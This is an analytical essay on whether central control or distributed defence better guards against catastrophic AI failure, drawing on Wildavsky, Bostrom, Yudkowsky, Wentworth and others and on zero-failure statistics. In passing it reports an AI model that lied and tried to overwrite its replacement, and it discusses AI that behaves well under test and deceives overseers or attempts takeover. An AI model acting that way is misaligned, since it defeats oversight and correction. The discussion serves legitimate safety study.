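# Learning from frequent bounded failures versus untested catastrophic failures in the control of advanced AI

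## Central control, distributed defence and the argument from learning

Advanced AI systems can have capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping to design a pathogen, that would do great harm if people misused them or lost control of the systems. People disagree about how to organise protection against these dangers. Some favour a central control regime, in which one authority, or a few bodies acting as one, decides who may build, hold or use the dangerous capabilities. Others favour distributed defence, in which many separately run defenders (firms, states, software maintainers, laboratories) protect themselves and none controls the rest.

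A common argument for distributed defence is that many defenders have many small failures, and each failure can teach people where their protection is weak. A central regime may run for years without a serious failure, and its operators may discover its worst weakness only when it causes a disaster. On this argument, distributed defence looks worse from year to year but does less harm in the long run. The argument depends on at least five separate empirical claims.

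### The two arrangements

In a simple version of central control, one licensed organisation keeps the most dangerous models in a few guarded data centres. A hospital or chip designer that wants to use one applies for access, and inspectors shut down anyone else who trains a comparable model. The licence holder could be a private company, a single government-led project or an international consortium. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, names all three as possible developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

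Versions of this already circulate, including a proposed "multinational AGI consortium" (MAGIC) and Plan C. Under Plan C, as EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes it, safety-minded laboratories would first gain a lead over developers they trust less and then push for a worldwide halt.

In distributed defence, thousands of organisations harden their own systems. For example, a hospital replaces old network software, and the volunteer who maintains a popular code library fixes a flaw that a stranger reported. A DNA synthesis company screens its customers' orders, and a school installs air filters that would slow an epidemic whatever its origin. No one can force all of them to act, and each can make its own mistakes.

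Most real arrangements fall between these pictures. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment. They study international institutions, which is a somewhat different matter from who holds dangerous models. A global rule-making body could leave every model in private hands, and one company could hold all the dangerous models without any treaty. Their findings from the history of treaties therefore apply to a single licensed project only by analogy.

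### Why people propose each

The most direct argument for central control is that one stolen or misused copy of a dangerous model might be enough to cause a disaster, so fewer holders mean fewer places where a disaster could start. Cihon and colleagues add, from the record of international bodies, that concentrated authority gives a body influence over others. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have left out trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. They also argue that centralisation saves effort, because separate AI bodies must each hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting.

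They count slowness and brittleness against centralisation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. Once a central institution exists, the features that keep it stable can also stop it from adapting. Lobbyists can focus on a single body, although powerful actors can also afford to send people to many small ones at once. The stakes are also higher because many issues sit "in a single basket". A flagship institution might discredit better proposals for years if it failed in public, or block them if it survived without achieving anything.

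Cihon and colleagues think the brittleness of central institutions depends mostly on their design, and that expiry dates or scheduled renegotiation can reduce it. They worry about locking in a bad design, which they think could be worse than having no central body, but they do not conclude that central institutions should be avoided.

The best-known programme for distributed defence comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. It calls for speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and for preferring those that work without a powerful centre. Examples include secure phones and browsers, air filtering, and vaccines that people can manufacture locally. Besides safety, Buterin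 gives a political reason for this approach. He argues that free and loosely governed societies can survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but that people end up needing a protector, possibly a permanent one, where attack is easy.

Buterin objects to central projects such as MAGIC mainly on grounds of trust. A consortium that built superintelligence would be well on its way to becoming a minimal world government, and he found few people willing to give anyone that position. In each of nine small online polls, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone to a monopoly held by a company, a government or a multinational body. The respondents were whoever happened to see the polls, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public, although they hardly varied.

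*d/acc* (2025), Buterin's follow-up essay, adds that the centre "is often itself the source of risk". Buterin cites Covid as an example, writing that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

Buterin favours distributed defence, but concedes in the 2025 essay that d/acc may be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away, and backs two stopgaps. The milder one is legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give owners everywhere a reason to secure their machines. The stronger one is a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures each week from major international bodies. Whoever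 held those signatures would have a narrow form of central control. Buterin expects such a measure to gain only a little time, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

By November 2026 Buterin seems to have concluded that attempts to slow AI are hopeless, and he fears a kind of safety that serves only a few, according to Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026). His alternative to Plan C still includes international oversight, along with distributed defences, open access to models and cryptographic checks, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

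The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a similar preference but start from a different expectation, that AI will behave much like earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their later essay for the institute, argues for resilience because it spreads defences across society, whereas keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands relies on one chokepoint.

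One can distrust the centre or dislike chokepoints without believing that distributed defenders learn from their failures, so these objections are not quite the argument from learning. Buterin comes close to it when he observes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, though he adds that this happens only when people make it happen. The closest match is the claim by supporters of "polycentric" governance, which has many centres of decision, that it lets people try different policies and learn from experience. Cihon and colleagues report this view without adopting it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had earlier made a general case for safety through trial and error.

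### Kinds of failure

The argument turns on a difference between failures that people can recover from and failures that they cannot.

A **bounded failure** does limited harm and leaves people able to investigate, repair and try again. The 2016 attacks on Ethereum are a clear example. Buterin says in *Ethereum in 30 minutes* that someone would find a bug in the software and the whole network would stop. The developers would fix the bug, and two or three days later someone would find another. This went on for a month. The early-morning calls were unpleasant, but the developers could keep repairing the network throughout.

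The damage to the ozone layer is a borderline case. It affected the whole planet, and the recovery has taken decades. It was bounded only because governments agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and kept to it. But the treaty encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments later had to amend it to deal with them.

A **terminal failure** is so large or lasting that it ends the chance to correct the arrangement that failed. Human extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is the clear example, but a failure can be terminal without mass death. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* also describes a totalitarian government whose AI surveillance leaves its opponents nowhere to regroup. If such a government can hold power forever, nobody can correct whatever mistake put it there.

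Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is harder to classify. Buterin expects that even the worst of these would leave islands of civilisation that could rebuild, so humanity would get another try. But the inspectors, the laboratories and the records of what went wrong might all be gone. The failure could then be terminal for the arrangement that was supposed to prevent it, even though people survived.

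A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the theft of a password that a guard cancels before the thief uses it. Near misses matter here because people might learn the lessons of a failure from them with very little harm.

The **hazard** of a failure is the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Small hazards add up over many years. With a constant terminal hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. With a hazard of 0.5%, it is about 78%. The argument from learning is a claim about which arrangement can lower the hazard over time.

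Finally, the **observability advantage** is the extra information people gain about an arrangement's weaknesses because its failures are frequent and visible. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 organisations has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. Investigators will have about 50 break-ins a year to study. A single project with the same annual risk will wait 20 years, on average, for its first. The 1,000 organisations are no better protected than the single project and together suffer far more break-ins, so the advantage lies only in what people can learn from those break-ins.

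### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument from learning runs as follows.

1. **Failures under distributed defence are frequent and bounded.** Somewhere a firm or a laboratory is always having trouble, and the trouble stays small enough to repair.
2. **People notice these failures and report them.** A break-in that the victim never detects, or keeps quiet about, teaches outsiders nothing.
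3. **The reports lead to repairs, and the repairs reach other defenders.** It is not enough for the victim to close the hole in its own system. Others with the same hole have to close theirs.
4. **The same repairs make a terminal failure less likely.** This relies on a shared-cause assumption, namely that small failures and the worst failure have causes in common, so that removing the causes of the small ones also lowers the hazard of the worst.
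5. **A central regime cannot get comparable information before it fails.** Near misses would have to tell its operators too little, and so would stress tests, meaning deliberate trials of a safeguard under attack or extreme conditions. The operators would also have to be unable to learn enough from other people's failures.

The conclusion is that distributed defence does less harm in the long run.

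If defenders have frequent failures, report them and share the repairs, they will get better at preventing the kinds of failure they already have. This is useful, but it bears on catastrophe only if the shared-cause premise holds, so that fixing a flaw in a hospital server, for example, helps to prevent much larger failures. The comparison with central control also needs the last premise, that drills teach less than accidents. Otherwise a central regime could learn as much from drills without suffering the damage. People who reject the argument may therefore disagree with different premises. The AI incidents of 2026, for instance, are most relevant to whether people report failures and share repairs.

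Distributed defenders learn from real harm, which comes before any benefit from the lessons. The conclusion about "the long run" therefore follows only if those lessons reduce later harm by enough to outweigh the early harm and any extra terminal hazard that distributed defence carries at the start.

### What the argument does not claim

People often mix the argument from learning with a claim about independence. Cihon and colleagues observe that a decentralised set of institutions fails as badly as a central one only if all its parts break at once. That is reassuring if the parts break independently. If ten institutions each have a one-in-ten chance of breaking in a given decade, the chance that all ten break is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if a single cause can break them all.

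Computers with separate owners can still fail together. Ethereum in 2016 was a distributed network, but nearly everyone on it ran the same program, Geth, so one bug could stop the whole network. The network has since become more varied. The share of Prysm, later its most popular program, fell from above 70% to below 45%. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin credits this fall to deliberate effort by the community, not to the market.

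The argument from learning depends to some extent on defenders not being independent, because one defender's repair helps another only if they share a weakness. When everyone ran Geth, a single bug could bring down the whole network, but a single fix also protected all of it. Defenders with nothing in common would rarely fail together, but they would also learn little from each other. A supporter of distributed defence who relies on both independence and shared lessons therefore has to say which weaknesses the defenders share and which they do not.

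The argument from learning requires only that informative failures come too rarely or too late under central control. A second claim, that any failure of central control is total, gets mixed in with it. Cihon and colleagues say only that a central failure is more likely to be severe. A licensed project could lose one model of modest ability, or have a small accident in one building, learn from it and continue with better security. If central failures were always total, that would be a reason to distribute power even among defenders who never learned anything.

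Whether control is central or distributed also doesn't settle how often it fails. For example, Buterin points out that thieves can try anonymously to steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, held in wallets under no common control, and that most of it has stayed unstolen for over a decade. The World Health Organization is highly centralised, yet its slowness to recognise that Covid was airborne was a failure that outsiders could see and criticise. A single licensed project with thousands of staff would have lost badges and badly configured servers every week. If it recorded them honestly, it could learn more about its own weaknesses than a handful of states that each guarded one laboratory and seldom admitted an accident.

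## Trial and error, and failures that allow no second trial

The argument from learning is older than the debate about AI. Wildavsky applied a version of it to nuclear power and other new technologies in the 1970s and 1980s. The main reply, from people who study human extinction, is that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone.

### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days later, rejected the obvious conclusion that the reactor's builders had made too little effort to remove the risk. Wildavsky thought the critics wanted a new rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will not go wrong. Nobody can guarantee that for anything new, and such a rule would have barred the steam engine.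 The first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Later ones are safer because people have used the early ones and removed the faults they found, so fewer trials leave more faults in place.

The letter also contains an early case against central control. People can anticipate a danger from experience or from theory. If experience is too dangerous to allow, they must rely on theory, and the dangers that are possible in theory are endless, though few ever occur. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small organisations can't compete, and the risks collect in a few large ones. Wildavsky expected serious accidents to become rarer as a result, because large organisations do prevent some of what they foresee. But he thought an unforeseen accident would be more likely to become a catastrophe, because the means of responding would be concentrated in a few places, the response would be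 uniform and probably both late and wrong, and the money needed for recovery would already have been spent on prevention.

This is close to the argument from learning, since a central regime would look safer for years and then fail badly. But Wildavsky based it on reasoning about how organisations behave and gave no figures.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned the reasoning into a general theory with two strategies, anticipation and resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes its description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and come out in better shape. People who rely on trial and error accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones.

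Wildavsky doubts the central mind because he doubts how much anyone can foresee. The 1979 letter quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who called the world the largest laboratory there is. Simon granted that learning from experience is costly, but thought that trying to anticipate experience by research and analysis is also costly and often much less reliable. The doubt applies to any planner who relies on foresight, including a small firm. It would apply less to a world authority that ran many trials and repaired what broke.

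Even so, Wildavsky never proposed relying on resilience alone, because that would overload people's capacity to respond. The letter recommends guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they come. Wildavsky would also have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply, because a country with several sources of energy can respond when one fails. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) went further in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that people who see their surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

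So Wildavsky would probably have agreed that people should try to prevent terminal failures in advance. But they would have to recognise such failures beforehand, which is hard because a central mind can foresee so little.

The safety engineers Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) object in *Variability* that resilience requires an error to happen first, and that the error may be fatal. They also complain that the idea has no clear limit. A town that can rebuild a collapsed bridge is resilient to bridge collapses, but few people would call the bridge safe for that reason.

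Engineers of the Minuteman missile could not repair it in flight, so they used fault-tree analysis. They listed the ways parts could fail and worked out which combinations would stop the missile from reaching its target. They could then use what they knew about the parts to prevent accidents that had never happened. Wildavsky's choice between experience and theory leaves out this middle course. But fault-tree analysis is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of the parts, and an analyst can't include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

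### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. Bostrom holds that people cannot manage such risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. He calls this trial-and-error approach "unworkable" because there would be no chance to learn afterwards. People therefore have to act on foresight and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent something that has never happened.

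Bostrom adds that humanity learned its habits of dealing with danger from disasters it survived, such as epidemics, world wars and the Chernobyl accident. Institutions that work well for those disasters may be poorly suited to terminal ones, and people may find it hard to take seriously something they have never seen.

Bostrom's list of ways for the world to end includes an entry for "something unforeseen", since it would be foolish to think that people have already imagined every significant risk. He and Wildavsky agree that foresight is incomplete. Wildavsky takes this as a reason to rely on recovery, but Bostrom holds that people cannot recover from these particular failures and so have to use whatever foresight they have. Neither strategy offers much protection against a terminal failure that nobody imagined.

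Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the point to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which distinguishes the time before an AI is able to kill everyone from the time after. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes this as the difference between failures you can observe and a failure that "kills the observer". Slow, continuous progress from one period to the other doesn't help by itself, because the methods people develop in the first period still have to work in the second.

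In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) illustrates this with space probes. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) The engineers of Viking 1 knew that nobody could repair the lander on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. This worked for six years. In November 1982 they sent an update that was meant to protect the battery but accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive corrections, so the engineers could not undo the mistake.

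The Mars Observer, launched ten years later, lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA lost the probe despite having experience with earlier probes, exact knowledge of the physics and equipment for testing on the ground.

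Yudkowsky expects the step to superintelligence to be much larger than the step from a test chamber to space. One reason is that any experiment people can survive differs from the dangerous case at least in that the AI cannot win. An AI that reasons well will know this and may behave differently because of it. Its good behavior in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it could win, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan is weak evidence that someone would not steal a billion dollars.

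The space probes show that engineers can know a great deal and still fail, but they don't show how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose missions that failed, and he says in the same essay that the engineers' methods succeed more often than not. A commenter makes a similar point about another example, the Maginot Line. German forces went around these French fortifications in 1940, and the commenter points out that Germany won even though it, like France, had only one chance. The case for a high risk from superintelligence therefore depends on the claim that people understand AI much less well than NASA understood space.

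### Errors that people fail to notice

Trial and error can also break down long before a catastrophe. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the normal process as trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and repeating until it works. Two well-known ways this can fail with AI are a sudden jump in ability and an AI that behaves well to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as important.

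One way trial and error can fail is that people hide problems. Suppose a software executive pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, the number falls, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human ratings of its behaviour has a similar effect. It corrects some faults but also rewards those that raters overlook, so the remaining faults are harder to see.

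People may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown the harm that lead did to people's minds, which took decades of large-scale use to appear. Asking an expert, or another AI, helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, and the lord knows too little to judge between them.

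A last difficulty is that trial and error improves whatever people measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and a system that learns only from that number will not distinguish the two.

These problems concern the second premise of the argument from learning, that people notice failures and report them. If thousands of defenders monitor the wrong metrics, they could suffer many failures and learn almost nothing from them.

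Wentworth concludes from this that people who want to reduce the risk should focus their research on worlds where trial and error fails for AI, because humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where it works.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) thinks this is too confident. Harms imagines an AI of roughly human level that thinks in readable language and is watched by a large, suspicious team. Its makers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction, and they try to improve it step by step. Harms expects them to fail, but sees no proof that they must. Harms roughly guesses a 25% chance of doom from a jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the makers want. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

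This estimate depends a good deal on the assumption that the dangers are independent. With the same guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if a team that avoids one danger also tends to avoid the others, or as low as zero if the dangers tend to affect different teams. Harms describes the numbers as thinking aloud, and they are useful mainly because they replace a division into two kinds of world with a range of probabilities.

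Wentworth answers that people who study something easy to observe to learn about something hidden are usually not measuring what they think they are. Wentworth thinks most fields with this problem either find a way around it, for example through customers who can recognise a bad product, or only appear to make progress.

This is a good reason to distrust easy measurements, but it does not restore the sharp division, because trial and error can fix some faults and miss others in the same world. Wentworth accepts that training on human ratings probably fixes some problems in the short run. Those repairs could be useful, for instance by making an AI reliable enough to help look for the remaining faults. How much people learn also depends on where they do the trials. They might learn little from problems that appear in ordinary use and more from cases that researchers build on purpose, or the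 reverse.

### "Nothing" and "not enough"

People can still learn before a final step that allows no second try. The missile engineers could learn a lot about a missile's parts on the ground, even though they could not repair it in flight.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky in 2022 of conflating the two claims. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places the critical try at the first moment when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He points out that before then people can still learn from failures that are not existential, for example by catching an AI trying to take over. Sam Marks,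 an AI safety researcher, adds that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to practise.

Yudkowsky denies having claimed that people can learn nothing. The Mars Observer would have failed earlier if people had known less, so their knowledge helped, but it was not enough to prevent the failure. One defender of the essay compares Christiano's reply to telling a painter that selling pictures brings in money, when the painter may not sell enough of them to pay the rent.

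Some of what people learn from weaker AI systems carries over to stronger ones, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. The remaining dispute is over how much carries over. Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, who works on the control of AI systems, both call this question quantitative and say that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle it. Marks expects some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability, and thinks that work with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. The size of the change depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

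The disputed quantity is the **transfer share**, *s*, the fraction of the terminal hazard that lessons from bounded failures can remove. If the terminal hazard is 1% a year and *s* is 0.4, perfect learning from bounded failures could reduce the hazard to 0.6% a year at best. Yudkowsky's position implies that *s* is small for superintelligence, while Marks's implies that it is large enough to justify a lot of effort. Neither has measured it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

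A deadline can also be mistaken for a critical try. A commenter on the essay reserves the term for an attempt that will probably rule out any later one, and gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If people can send a mission early, watch it fail and send another, the asteroid only sets a time limit. If their sole defence is a shield close to Earth, they will find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. To keep trial and error useful, people can therefore look for ways to fail sooner, while there is still time to respond.

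Even an early failure helps only if people recognise it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that warnings are unlikely to be clear and that many have already come. One of their examples is a version of OpenAI's o1 model that lied and tried to overwrite the model meant to replace it.

### Learning from use

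AI developers have their own version of trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, people could only practise for AGI by treating weaker systems with great caution, so OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If each resembles the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use and misuse the current one.

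OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it includes an irrecoverable loss of human thriving among the possible harms. The company says that if a model is too dangerous, it may test the model in controlled settings or limit it to trusted users. By 2026 OpenAI's *Research and releases* page listed an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

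Iterative deployment doesn't require distributed control. A company can keep its model on its own computers, let millions of people use it, and collect their reports in one place. A single licensed project could do the same with any model safe enough to offer to the public. It would learn less about models it withheld from the public, but independent defenders without access to those models would have the same difficulty.

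Narayanan and Kapoor's case for learning from use does not rely on the developer's good sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also think methods that try to establish the risks in advance are poorly suited to AI, because the risks are so hard to determine before people use it.

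Their case against keeping AI in few hands is also partly about learning. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. And if many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The paperclip robot fails early and visibly, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, since defenders can inspect the inside of a model and use other AIs to help detect it. Whether early trials protect against this kind of AI therefore depends on how well defenders can detect deception.

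They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth. The astronomers settled the matter by measuring the asteroid's path, without waiting for an impact. AI researchers would need a comparable way to find the answer before the dangerous system exists.

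Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute opposes Bostrom more directly. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who does not really agree with it, the essay objects to extraordinary measures partly because they restrict activity in response to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when failures are bounded. With a terminal failure, the demonstration comes too late, so waiting is safe only if smaller harms of the same kind come first and people act on them.

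Narayanan and Kapoor expect early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection to help whatever happens. But they concede that their proposals for open models and for several competing regulators instead of one could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these two cautiously and being ready to change course. With open models, however, a mistake could remove the means of correcting it, as it did with the Viking lander, because nobody can recall a model once people everywhere have copied it.

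### Many defenders can also have only one try

The argument made by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares counts against waiting for a disaster, and against any arrangement that can suffer a terminal failure. That includes distributed defence as well as central control, which they are often read as supporting.

Wentworth gives an example that involves no central authority. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds one in a garage, finds that it works and shares the plans. Soon people everywhere have clean power. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that. Thousands of independent owners run their generators successfully without revealing the danger, so the generators are already in every town by the time someone discovers it.

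Bostrom has a similar worry about tiny self-copying machines, which might be much easier to build as a weapon than to defend against. If so, one malicious person could do terminal damage before a defence existed, and people would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands until then. Yudkowsky likewise argues that if a plan to have many superintelligent AIs restrain one another fails as a whole, everyone dies, however many AIs took part.

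Distribution helps when a failure stays where it started. One company may collapse after a break-in, while its competitors read about it and repair their own systems. If a failure can spread everywhere, each additional holder of the dangerous capability adds another chance for one to start. Suppose the theft of a certain model would be terminal no matter who lost it. A single guarded project with a 1% chance of theft each year has an annual terminal hazard of 1%. A hundred holders with a 0.1% chance each have a combined annual hazard of about 9.5% if the thefts are independent. To match the single project, they would have to learn enough to cut each holder's chance to about 0.01%.

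The single project's operators may believe their hazard is 1% when it is really 20%. They could be monitoring the wrong metrics, like Wentworth's executive, or relying on a plan designed for earlier threats, like the French army in 1940.

These figures apply only to people who hold the dangerous capability. Hospitals that update their network software and DNA companies that screen their orders contribute to a distributed defence, but they hold nothing that could cause a terminal failure, so adding more of them does not create new places for a catastrophe to start.

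## What years without a catastrophe show

People cannot study a terminal failure afterwards, so they usually have to judge an arrangement by the years it has gone without one. The operators of a central regime might cite those years as evidence that it is safe. However, there is a statistical limit to how much safety such a record can establish, and a few decades without a terminal failure cannot establish much.

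### The bound from zero failures

Suppose that the hazard has the same value, p, every year, and that the years are independent, so that a quiet year makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of one quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out a value of p if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. A hazard therefore survives at 95% confidence as long as

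(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p can be at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For example, if a drug harms none of the 1,500 people in a trial, it could still harm up to about one person in 500.

By the exact formula, 20 years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly hazard as high as nearly 14%. An arrangement with that hazard would have about one chance in 1,800 of lasting another 50 years, while one with a hazard of 0.1% would have a 95% chance. The 20-year record does not rule out either hazard. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the hazard is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

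The 14% is an upper bound, and the true hazard may be far lower. The bound also depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula that works for other levels. At 80% confidence, the bound for 20 years without a catastrophe falls to 7.7%, which is still much too high to be reassuring about human extinction.

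Years without a catastrophe are evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a failure. When a medical trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. People could miss the beginning of a catastrophe even though they would notice a completed one. For example, a project could report 20 years without a catastrophe even if a spy copied a dangerous model in year 12 and has not used it yet.

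### How far the starting belief decides the answer

A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate of the hazard instead of an upper limit. It starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible hazard before the record began, and then gives more weight to the hazards that make the record more likely. With a uniform prior, every hazard from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After n years without a catastrophe, the average hazard is the integral of p(1 − p)^n divided by the integral of (1 − p)^n, both from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n + 2).

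| Quiet years | Highest hazard at 95% confidence | Average hazard from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The uniform prior is a strange choice for a catastrophe, because it implies an average hazard of 50% a year before any evidence. It is equivalent to starting with two imaginary years, including one with a catastrophe. Someone more optimistic might start with 1,000 imaginary years, including one with a catastrophe, for an expected hazard of 0.1% a year. Twenty real years without a catastrophe would lower that estimate only to 0.098%. Someone who started with ten imaginary years, including one with a catastrophe, would go from 10% to 3.3% after the same 20 years, which is still 34 times the optimist's estimate.

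Software engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an observer with no prior opinion, relying on testing alone, should give even odds that a program will run without failure for as long as it already has. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 20 years without a catastrophe justify even odds on another 20.

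A strong prior can shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who have tested a program for 1,000 hours without a failure can give it even odds of running for a million hours only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test. The test raised their confidence by only four percentage points. Operators who feel sure of a control regime after 20 years without a catastrophe are likewise relying mostly on their reasons for trusting its design, though those reasons may be good.

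### Many defenders, one record

Distributed defence produces much more data, so it seems to avoid this difficulty. Suppose that 50 defenders keep records for 20 years, or 1,000 defender-years, and report 200 bounded failures. The estimated rate is 20% per defender per year. Its standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. The interval would be wider if one flaw often hit many defenders at once, but the defenders would still know their rate of bounded failure quite well.

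However, this distributed system has also gone 20 years without a terminal failure. The same weak bound therefore applies to it as to a central regime, and its terminal hazard could be as high as 14% a year. The 200 bounded failures can narrow this range only if they are related to terminal failure, and counting them does not show that they are.

Counting defender-years instead of calendar years does not lower the ceiling on the hazard of a terminal failure. Suppose such a failure always starts with a single defender. Since 1,000 defender-years have passed without one, the rule of three puts the hazard per defender below about 0.3% a year. But the failure could start with any of the 50 defenders, so the ceiling on the total hazard is again about 14% a year. Adding defenders lowers the ceiling for each of them but increases the number of places where the failure could start, and the two effects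 cancel.

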